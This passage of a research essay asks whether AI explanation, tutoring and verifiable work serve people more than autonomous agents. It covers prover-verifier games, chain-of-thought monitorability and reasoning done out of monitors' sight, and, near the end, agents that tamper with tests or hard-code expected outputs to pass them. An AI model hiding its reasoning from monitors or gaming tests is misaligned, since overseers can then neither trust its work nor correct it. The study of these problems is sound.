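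The text also works as memory. To multiply 47 by 36, a model can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then it only has to add the two written numbers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or CoT. Ward, Gould and Woodruff attribute most of the gains in AI capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

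This example supports the critics better than the one in which an AI reads a summary meant for a programmer. In that case, they had to show that the AI was missing the same information as the programmer. In this case, the model is reading its own steps, and it clearly doesn't have the number 1,410 until it has worked it out. If setting out clear steps and reasoning well are the same skill, any work on how a model explains things is also work on its ability to act autonomously.

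Some evidence suggests that how useful an explanation is to people is at least related to how useful it is to models. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) tested whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same answer. People rated reasoning higher when it did, though the comparison covered only four combinations of models.

However, the mechanism doesn't require steps that anyone else can follow. The model only needs to write down what it can't work out in one pass, in any form it can use.

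### Rewarding only the answer

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how rewarding only correct answers affects the legibility of a model's reasoning, or how easily a given reader can follow and check it. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school mathematics using this reward. Its accuracy rose a good deal, but its solutions grew longer, began to solve each question in several ways, and ended up largely unintelligible.

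The researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The contractors reliably judged solutions from before the training, but became slower and less accurate as the training went on. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model often got wrong, where people most need to be able to check its answers.

To keep the solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. Instructions tell the prover to be either "helpful", which means writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or "sneaky", which means writing wrong ones that convince it. Each round has two stages:

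1. The researchers train a verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from all the provers so far.
2. They train the prover, in both roles, to convince that verifier.

If V′ is a solution's score minus the average score for that question, the most successful version of the prover's reward was:

- V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
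- −V′ if V′ is above zero but the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or below

The helpful prover therefore gets a reward of −1 for a correct solution that the verifier scores as less convincing than average, so its solutions have to be clear as well as correct.

By the end of training, the helpful prover was considerably more accurate than at the start, and contractors could check its solutions as well as they could before training. But it was less accurate than the model rewarded only for answers. The researchers call this gap in accuracy a "legibility tax".

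The game supports the critics in one respect. Although the reward used no human judgements, solutions that were easier for a small AI to check were also easier for people to check, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues. A company that wanted its agents to check one another's work might therefore produce clearer explanations for people by accident. But the legibility tax gives a company that only wants right answers a reason not to train for checkable solutions. The verifier also had to be much weaker than the prover. One with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, while one of equal size failed to make the solutions legible.

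Later work suggests that developers may avoid the tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions so that they are easier to check. The system lost no accuracy, and its solutions looked more legible, though the researchers had not yet measured this with human readers. They also suspect that the original tax arose partly because the prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

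A translator like this would make explanation a separate part of the system. The solver finds its answers without it, so improving the translator doesn't make the solver better at solving problems. The translator could still help an agent indirectly, if a verifier used the clearer text to catch the agent's mistakes.

### Reasoning that helps its author more than its readers

Kirchner and colleagues studied one family of models, which is now old. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 12 newer models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school logic puzzles. The researchers used only problems that all the large models had solved. They cut each model's written reasoning off at various points and asked two much weaker models to finish the problem from there. Reasoning scored higher the more often the weaker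 models succeeded, averaged over all the cut-off points.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |

Among 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped weaker models less, with a correlation of −0.39. The tendency is weak, the sample is small, and Kimi-K2-Thinking was a clear exception. But if reasoning well and explaining well were the same skill, one would expect a positive correlation. A strong model can probably skip steps that a weaker reader needs to see.

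The text that helps a model learn can also differ from the text people find clear. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about which events overlapped in time. The training text was DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards, or a short correct derivation produced by a program. Raw reasoning gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models.

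The researchers then showed each kind of text to 25 people. Raw reasoning scored lowest for how well people understood it, at 3.46 out of 5 compared with 4.27 to 4.56 for the other three, and they found it much more tiring to read. They generally rated the program's derivations the clearest, but those were among the least useful for training.

The results cover only small models and one type of question, and people's ratings don't measure how much they understood. Even so, a developer who used these results to choose training data for an agent would pick the text that people liked least.

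### Getting an understanding into a person's head

An explanation that a model gives after answering should be judged by what the person can do with it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy changed by between −2 and +6 percentage points, depending on the type of question. The explanations therefore raised people's confidence much more than they improved their understanding of the model.

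*When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez et al., 2025) distinguishes a model's ability to solve problems from its ability to pass on understanding. The study's 118 participants discussed strategies for a problem with an AI, then carried out the solution alone. Because the model couldn't hand over an answer, a participant's success depended on what they had taken from the discussion. Models with higher benchmark scores generally had more successful partners, but the relationship was inconsistent, and some models were far from the trend. The researchers concluded that developers need to work on knowledge transfer specifically.

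That is roughly what the comparative claim requires, but the general trend also supports the critics. A model that can't solve a problem is unlikely to explain it well, so some of the benefit to people comes from general ability.

General ability doesn't seem to give a model a sense of what people find hard. According to The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge"*, researchers asked more than 20 models to estimate how difficult exam questions would be for human students, and found that the smarter models were no better at seeing where students struggle. Such a model may carefully explain an easy step and skip one that confuses students.

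*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) uses a stricter test of explanation. One group of people briefly studies examples of a task, while another studies the examples along with a machine's explanation. Both groups then work through new examples without help, and the explanation succeeds only if the group that had it does better. The researchers concluded that explanations written by language models are not yet good enough to teach people the strategy used in the study.

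### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without having to explain anything. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of what it had learned and teach it to people.

The researchers looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that corresponded to plans, and called these patterns concepts. They kept a concept only if it contained something absent from human games and another AI could learn it from examples. They then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700.

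The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions without help. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for the same positions. Finally they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Each grandmaster saw 36 or 48 puzzles in all, which works out at 12 or 16 per stage, so the percentages correspond to the following numbers of puzzles:

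| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The fourth grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before. The puzzles before and after were different and may not have been equally hard, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may be luck or practice.

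The grandmasters' comments suggest that they learned something. In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, and then retreated. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but after seeing the calculation, the player could explain why the provoked pawn move weakened the other side. The same player found none of the four moves for that concept before studying it and two afterwards.

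One grandmaster did not learn another concept, valuing space and active pieces above material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before any teaching, but missed its move in a later position that illustrated the same idea. Schut and colleagues think the concept may be inherently difficult or may need more examples. They also noticed that grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, perhaps because they still trusted familiar principles more.

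This is probably the clearest case of an explanation that its author doesn't need. AlphaZero played just as well before anyone taught the grandmasters, so the relative uplift from the lessons was very high. But a developer could also use the methods for finding and testing these concepts to improve a program. The researchers tested whether a concept was teachable by trying to teach it to an AI student, so a developer could train one with the same examples. They also found that strengthening a known chess concept inside AlphaZero's network could improve its choice of moves in puzzles about that concept.

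### Reasoning that a model never writes down

If agents always had to write out their reasoning, people could read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, called this a unique opportunity for safety because people can check the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warned that the opportunity might be fragile.

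Models can already do some reasoning without writing it down. Ward, Gould and Woodruff's team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks and had them answer without writing out any reasoning first. For each model, the team estimated how long a person would typically take on questions the model got right half the time. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. That figure has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a plausible range of 167 to 691 days.

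If the trend continues, models will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what a model could work out unseen, and they don't suggest that current models are deliberately hiding anything. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found that the length of task they could manage doubled every 182 days. Performance with written reasoning has been improving about twice as fast as performance without it, so written reasoning remains very important to agents for now.

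The improvement in unwritten reasoning seems to come largely from better pre-training. Researchers measure pre-training partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve its unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's researchers consider this an imperfect guide to how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their figures.

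Released models may already show this change. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

This matters for differential development because better pre-training is one of the most ordinary kinds of AI progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model now needs to write 500 words to solve a problem, and that a person can follow most of them. If the next model needs only 50, the other 450 would still help the person but not the model. Clear explanation would then help an agent working alone less than it does now, which would strengthen the comparative claim. Scaling alone would also no longer give people readable reasoning, which would strengthen the counterfactual claim.

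A model that solves a problem without writing out its reasoning could still explain the solution clearly afterwards, and stronger models may well write better explanations. But readers would have no written reasoning to compare the explanation with. That matters a great deal for a recommendation to dismiss an employee, but little for a mathematical solution, because readers can check its steps directly.

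Developers can take steps to keep a model's written reasoning informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to follow than a larger one, but it uses more computing. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about the output that follows. They tried this on three models whose written reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and the reasoning improved in all three. The training also helped models whose reasoning had not deteriorated. The result suggests that developers can deliberately improve legibility, although reasoning that predicts the output well isn't necessarily pleasant or easy for a person to read.

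### Why agents still need clear notes

Critics can fairly reply that silent reasoning stays inside one model, so teams of agents and agents on long jobs will still depend on written notes. Companies will therefore have reason to train models to write good notes, even if each model needs fewer words for its own thinking.

Companies also have their own reasons to want a readable record. If an agent deletes the wrong files, somebody will want to know why, and may ask a small, cheap model to search the record first. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning that helped weaker models finish a problem also tended to help weak AI monitors check it, at least in mathematics and logic. Kirchner and colleagues found that making text clearer to a small verifier also made it clearer to people, so some of what companies spend on notes for AIs will probably benefit human readers too.

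But an AI reader can handle much more text than a person can. Of the four models whose reasoning most helped weaker AIs, three wrote about 3,800 to 4,800 tokens per problem, and up to 31% of their steps were repetitive. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens and ranked seventh. A subagent can read several thousand tokens in moments and ignore the repetition, while participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study found long raw reasoning exhausting. Formal proofs are a more extreme case, because software can check thousands of lines that hardly anyone would want to read.

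The manager with the broken website needs a writer who can leave out most of this and knows which parts the manager will care about. Rewarding a model's notes for how well another AI continues the work gives the model little reason to learn that. Thinking Machines Lab complains in *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) that most recent research has focused on intelligence and autonomy, and offers grants of $100,000 for work on interaction with people. One suggested topic is getting AI to explain complicated results to people with graphics and web pages, whereas an orchestrator could usually take the numbers behind a chart directly.

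## Is teaching a skill that serves only people?

A tutor who explains fractions well has still failed if the student can't add two of them next week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) therefore recommends testing learners without AI, after a delay, and on problems that differ from the ones they practised. By that standard, teaching may be the strongest example of a capability that serves only people. Asking a clarifying question also helps an agent, because it improves the agent's work on its current task. Teaching someone to add fractions doesn't help an agent working alone, because the agent can already add them.

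Critics can reply that an agent may use the abilities involved in teaching even if it has no use for the result. The learner may also be another AI.

### The parts of teaching

When a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5, a good tutor has to do several things at once. Some of these would be much more useful to an autonomous agent than others.

| Part of teaching | In the example | Use to an agent working alone |
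|---|---|---|
| Knowing the subject | The sum is 5/6 | High: the agent needs right answers too |
| Diagnosing the error | The student added the tops and the bottoms | High: agents have to find faulty steps in their own and their subagents' work |
| Choosing the next hint | Asking whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2 | Some: an orchestrator might guide a stuck subagent, but can usually just pass on what it knows |
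| Withholding the answer | Not mentioning 5/6 | Almost none: it slows the work down |
| Sustaining effort | Encouraging the student after a second wrong try | Little among AIs, which don't get bored; more if the agent depends on people's labour |

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on most of these parts separately. One test covers scaffolding, which means guiding a learner with questions and hints. To score it, the researchers trained a small model to prefer replies that guide the student over replies that give the answer away. The scaffolding score is how often this scorer prefers the tested model's reply to a human teacher's. Another version of the test adds detailed instructions on how to teach.

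| Model | Solving problems | Locating a student's mistake | Scaffolding | Scaffolding with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

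The mathematics specialist, Qwen2.5-Math, solved 88% of the problems and almost never beat the human teachers. But LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, did well on both expertise and pedagogy, so Macina and colleagues' conclusion that the two form a trade-off seems too strong. Across all eight models they tested, solving correlates at about 0.72 with locating mistakes and −0.06 with scaffolding, though the second figure would be about 0.33 without Qwen2.5-Math. Locating mistakes still seems more closely tied to general ability than scaffolding is, as the critics would expect of a skill that agents share.

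GPT-4o's score rose from 0.50 to 0.82 when the researchers told it how to teach. It apparently already had much of the ability but didn't tend to use it. The models tested date from 2024, and the score measures the style of a reply, not whether anyone learned from it.

### Training a model to tutor

If teaching and solving are partly separate, a developer should be able to improve one without the other. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model. The tutor held whole conversations with a simulated student, another small model, about mathematics problems that the student often got wrong. Its reward for each conversation was:

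reward = s − λ(1 − p)

Here s is the share of the student's answers that were right after the conversation, and p is 1 if AI judges accepted the tutoring as helpful and free of leaked answers, and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ sets how much the judges' verdict matters.

With λ at 0, the tutor raised the student's success rate by 36 percentage points, mainly by giving away the solution, which it did in 90% of conversations. With λ at 0.75, it raised the success rate by 25 points and gave away the solution in 11% of conversations. The untrained model raised it by 11 points and gave away the solution in 29%. A model ten times larger, also untrained, raised it by 39 points but gave away the solution in 61%, so the larger model's advantage came mostly from giving students the answer.

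Training the tutor did not make it better at solving problems. One version, trained under a stricter form of the penalty, fell from 75.4% to 73.6% on competition mathematics and from 86.8% to 86.1% on school mathematics. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe this as preserving the model's reasoning. The version with λ at 0.75 fell further, from 87% to 79% on MathTutorBench's problem-solving test. Training the model to imitate good tutoring conversations, instead of rewarding it for producing them, lowered its competition mathematics score by 9.4 points.

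The comparative claim requires an advance like this, which helps the student a good deal and leaves the tutor slightly worse at working alone. But the student here was a model whose weights never changed. It retried the problem with the tutoring conversation still in its context, so the experiment can't show that it learned anything. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that showing learning requires a delayed test on new problems, and that they had not tried their tutor on real students.

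### When the learner is another model

Models also teach other models, and in this case the student's weights do change. In distillation for reasoning, a developer has a strong model work through thousands of problems, keeps the written reasoning that reached the right answer, and often has another model tidy it up. The developer then trains a weaker model to predict that text word by word. Afterwards the weaker model can solve new problems on its own, which is also the test of whether a human teacher has succeeded.

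The strong model in this process is only a teacher by accident, because its developer rewarded it for solving. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained one to teach. The three work at Sakana AI, a Japanese company. They gave their model each problem together with its solution, so it had only to write the explanation connecting them. In simplified form, the reward was:

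reward = log P(solution | question, explanation) − λ × D

The student model computes the probability P, which is high if the explanation makes the right solution likely. On its own, P would reward a teacher for repeating the solution. D prevents that by measuring how far the teacher's choice of each word departs from what the student would predict from the question and the explanation so far. A step that makes sense only to somebody who has seen the answer therefore lowers the teacher's reward.

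Cetin and colleagues compared the resulting students with students trained by ordinary distillation on cleaned-up reasoning from far larger models. The scores below are averages over two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test.

| Student | Before training | After ordinary distillation | After the trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1,000 examples | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7B, 17,000 examples | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
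| 32B, 1,000 examples | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32B, 17,000 examples | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The teacher, with 7 billion parameters, improved a student more than four times its size. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that teaching serves only people, because the teacher's reward comes close to a definition of good teaching and a laboratory could use the students as agents.

However, the teacher's advantage over ordinary distillation was 5 to 6 points with 1,000 examples and 2 to 3 with 17,000. A student model can make up for mediocre teaching by training on more examples. A person learning algebra will never read 17,000 worked solutions, so good teaching probably matters much more to people. The reward also favored explanations that a small language model could easily predict, and in Bhambri and colleagues' experiment, the text that taught models best was the hardest for people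 to follow.

Agents can also learn from written lessons without any change to their weights. *SkillNet* (2026) describes a shared library of "skills", or instructions that agents can download and follow. So far, agents seem to use such lessons more readily than they write them. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents that were training other models consulted a skill library 18 to 60 times per run on average. None of them recorded a new skill, although one of the skills explained how to do so.

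### What happens to people who learn with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that students can produce better work with AI but learn less from it. The study involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, it covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and the third with GPT Tutor. Both tools used GPT-4, but GPT Tutor also had input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

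A version of the paper titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that GPT Base improved students' performance during practice by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than students who had never had it. The GPT Tutor group only matched those students, KQED reported, so even the careful version did not help them learn more.

GPT Base would still look like a success if judged by relative uplift. That measure would need to include what people can do after they lose access to the AI in order to account for teaching.

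Professionals may face the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 mostly junior software developers two tasks using Trio, a programming library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code on request. They finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, they averaged 50%, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to oversee what AI writes.

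Anthropic, which ran the experiment, also grouped the AI users by how they had worked with the assistant, which was the same for all of them. Four handed it all the coding and averaged 39%. Two others let it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. Seven asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, averaging 65%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own way of working, so the most curious may simply have learned more.

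Stanford researchers reviewed the wider evidence in AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), which Schwartz (2026) covered for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*. Walker, Fesler and colleagues found strong causal evidence in 52 of the 1,686 papers in a repository. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it produce work for them, though neither use helped consistently. A few studies found that gains lasted up to a week, but none has yet shown that they last much longer.

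The review also casts doubt on one of the listed teaching skills, withholding answers. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Those who immediately received the answer with an explanation did better on a later test than those who first received encouragement and hints. Perhaps withholding answers matters mainly when students would otherwise copy them, as many did with GPT Base. But in another experiment in the review, making students attempt a task before using AI had no significant benefit. If withholding answers is often unhelpful, benchmarks and training rewards that penalise every revealed answer encourage models to withhold answers even when people don't need them to.

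Sustaining effort may be the greater difficulty. *Access is Not Enough* reports two trials of an AI reading tutor for primary school pupils. Nearly half of the pupils left to use it on their own never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Results are more positive in a third group of studies. Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, counted 49 broadly positive results among 75 studies, 16 mixed or null ones and 10 negative ones. These counts give little indication of how large the benefit is. Pooled estimates may be a worse guide, since Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit that found serious flaws in that kind of research.

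### Teaching and persuasion

Teachers need to be able to diagnose misunderstandings, and so do con artists. Suppose a saver thinks that a fund's 2% annual fee will cost them 2% of their money in total. In a hypothetical case, £10,000 growing at 5% a year becomes about £43,200 after 30 years, but only about £24,300 if the fee cuts growth to 3%. A tutor who notices the saver's mistake can explain this calculation, while an agent selling the fund can notice it and say nothing.

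Other teaching skills also have uses outside teaching. Leading questions can bring people to a false conclusion that they think they reached themselves, and the skill of keeping a student working could be used to keep a customer on an app. A tutor may rightly withhold an answer for the student's own good, but few people would want a financial adviser to do the same.

Developers need to choose tests carefully if they want to reward a tutor for improving learners' understanding rather than for influencing them. If they rely on learners' ratings, they may get a tutor that is pleasant but ineffective, since Walker and colleagues found that students often enjoy AI tools that don't improve their learning. A better test would give the saver several unfamiliar funds to judge, including a bad one that the tutor had recommended. A saver who understood the lesson could reject that fund, while one who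 had only come to trust the tutor probably wouldn't. Rewarding the model when savers pass this test discourages manipulation during training, but the model can still find out what people misunderstand.

### Ability or purpose

Teaching therefore doesn't serve only people, because models can learn from a teacher and agents can use its insight into people. The claim that it serves people more than agents is much better supported. Walker and colleagues describe a five-month trial by Chung and colleagues, in which 770 Taiwanese high school students learned programming with the same GPT-4o tutor. Some students got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, software chose each problem based on how the student was working. This second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without AI. GPT-4o itself was unchanged, so an agent built on it gained nothing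 directly. A developer might use the same idea to order a model's training problems, but would have to find out separately which order suits a model.

The counterfactual claim depends on whether ordinary progress would have produced equally good teachers. Some evidence suggests it would. In Pardos and Bhandari's *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), 274 people practised mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Learning gains did not differ significantly between the ChatGPT and human-tutor groups, even though ChatGPT was a general chatbot.

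Other evidence suggests the opposite. Between the smallest and largest Llama models on MathTutorBench, the problem-solving score rose from 0.60 to 0.91, but scaffolding didn't improve at all. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, whose teachers built lessons around Gemini's tutoring feature. Classes that used it for eight weeks gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Students who were already good at mathematics benefited most. The researchers want to help weaker students more, but wrote that this "will not come for free" from making AI more accurate or better at explaining. Gemini is Google's own product, and teachers did much of the work in the trial, but Google has little reason to understate what better models can do.

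Whether a model teaches seems to depend largely on the purpose its developer sets. GPT Base and GPT Tutor had the same abilities but very different effects. To set that purpose well, developers need to test what people can later do on their own, which is slower and more expensive than checking an answer.

Some ability is probably also specific to teaching people, such as foreseeing which step will confuse a twelve-year-old or when that child is about to give up. In the research that The Decoder described, models with greater general ability were no better at judging what students find hard. If simulated students make different mistakes from children, models can't learn this from them, and developers would have to collect data from real lessons. A record of which hints helped which children would improve a tutor considerably and a coding agent hardly at all, though a company advertising to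 children might also want it.

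## Who gains from checkable work: human checkers or agents checking themselves?

Developers can check many kinds of AI work much sooner than they can check tutoring. A person can check a proof, a program with tests or a report with links to its sources without trusting its author. That seems clearly useful to people, especially if the author is an AI that may be careless or dishonest.

People want this kind of check on their own work too. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of the mathematician Peter Scholze, who asked in December 2020 for a computer check of one of his own proofs. A team of volunteers finished the check in July 2022. But an agent can also use a checker, and it can tolerate being wrong far more often than Scholze can.

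### Many attempts and a cheap checker

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 20%, ten attempts give 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A person or a machine still has to check the attempts to find a successful one. The table uses invented figures, with 30 minutes per check for a person and three seconds for a machine.

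| Attempts | Success with a perfect checker | Success if the checker passes 5% of wrong answers | Most time a person needs | Most time a machine needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 30 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 67% | 62% | 2.5 hours | 15 seconds |
| 10 | 89% | 78% | 5 hours | 30 seconds |
| 20 | 99% | 83% | 10 hours | 1 minute |

A person who stops at the first success would spend an average of just over two hours on ten attempts, and at most five hours.

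On these figures, the claim that people gain more than agents is false. An agent that can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones succeeds 20% of the time, and a perfect automatic checker raises that to 89%. A person with half an hour gains the same 69 points, so the relative uplift is 1. A person with five hours could already reach 89% by hand, so the checker saves them hours but doesn't raise their success rate.

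Repeated attempts help less in practice because some problems are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems however often it tries.

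Imperfect checkers also impose a ceiling. Let s be the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, and a the chance that the attempt is both accepted and right. For a single task, Iyengar shows that success after N attempts is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

which can never exceed a/s. In the table's third column, a is 0.2 and s is 0.24, so no number of attempts will take the agent past 83%. Choosing the most common answer is a weaker check still. It levelled off near 43% for the Llama model, although at least one attempt was right on 98% of problems. An agent's gain from repeated attempts therefore depends heavily on how good its checker is, and the best checkers are in mathematics.

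### Proofs

Lean is a programming language in which people and AIs can write mathematical proofs. It represents a statement as a type, much as other languages have types for numbers and text, and a proof as an item of that type. For example, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks whether the item has the right type. Authors mostly use shortcuts that build these items for them, and a faulty shortcut does no harm because the kernel checks the result.

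Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or why. The kernel has had bugs, including one that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026, but Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody has yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate.

The same property makes Lean an excellent source of verifiable rewards. Axiom Math's *verify proof* service runs Lean checks for other programs and returns true or false. A model can then practise on an enormous number of statements without a mathematician reading its work.

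Most mathematics isn't written in Lean, so the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model to check proofs in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) first describes a verifier, which lists a proof's flaws and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the score mathematicians had given the same proof. But it could still give a bad proof the right score while listing flaws that weren't there. The researchers trained another model to check whether the listed flaws were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's score.

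They then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. Before this training, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. In simplified form, the new reward was

0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the model's own assessment)

so a model that had written a bad proof did better by admitting it.

On the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the most promising proofs to fix the flaws it had found, until a proof passed all 64 checks or it had done 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90.

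A mathematician could use the same verifier to find mistakes in a draft. But much of the benefit came from repeated checking, and a person would be unlikely to go through 4,096 assessments of 64 proofs. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers stopped using human labels because repeated AI checks agreed well with the experts.

### Software tests

A software test runs a program on a particular input and checks the output against the expected result. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, whereas a proof can cover every case. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that converted a compression program to Lean, passed the program's tests, and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Few programs have such proofs, so coding agents mostly rely on tests.

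*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) explains how Alibaba's researchers turn old bug fixes from real projects into training tasks. They separate each repair from the tests that came with it, restore the broken code, ask the model to repair it, and reward the model if the tests pass. A task qualifies only if its tests fail on the broken code and pass on the programmers' repair.

Tests made this way may not match the instructions. Some check for things that are not in the instructions, and some require the agent to reproduce a typo in the original. A model can also pass without solving the problem, for example by finding the original fix online or tampering with the tests. The Qwen Team used an AI judge to remove poor tasks and monitored the model's behaviour for shortcuts. On three benchmarks, the rate of passes using shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the rate of passes without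 them rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

Agents also run tests while they work, to see what still needs fixing. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with tests that checked each feature separately and that they could run as often as they liked. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group the results. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would, and added no new requirements.

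Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of the programs failed hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent, asked for a compiler, wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up the right output for each test it had seen. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so some of the gap was probably due to poor engineering rather than cheating.

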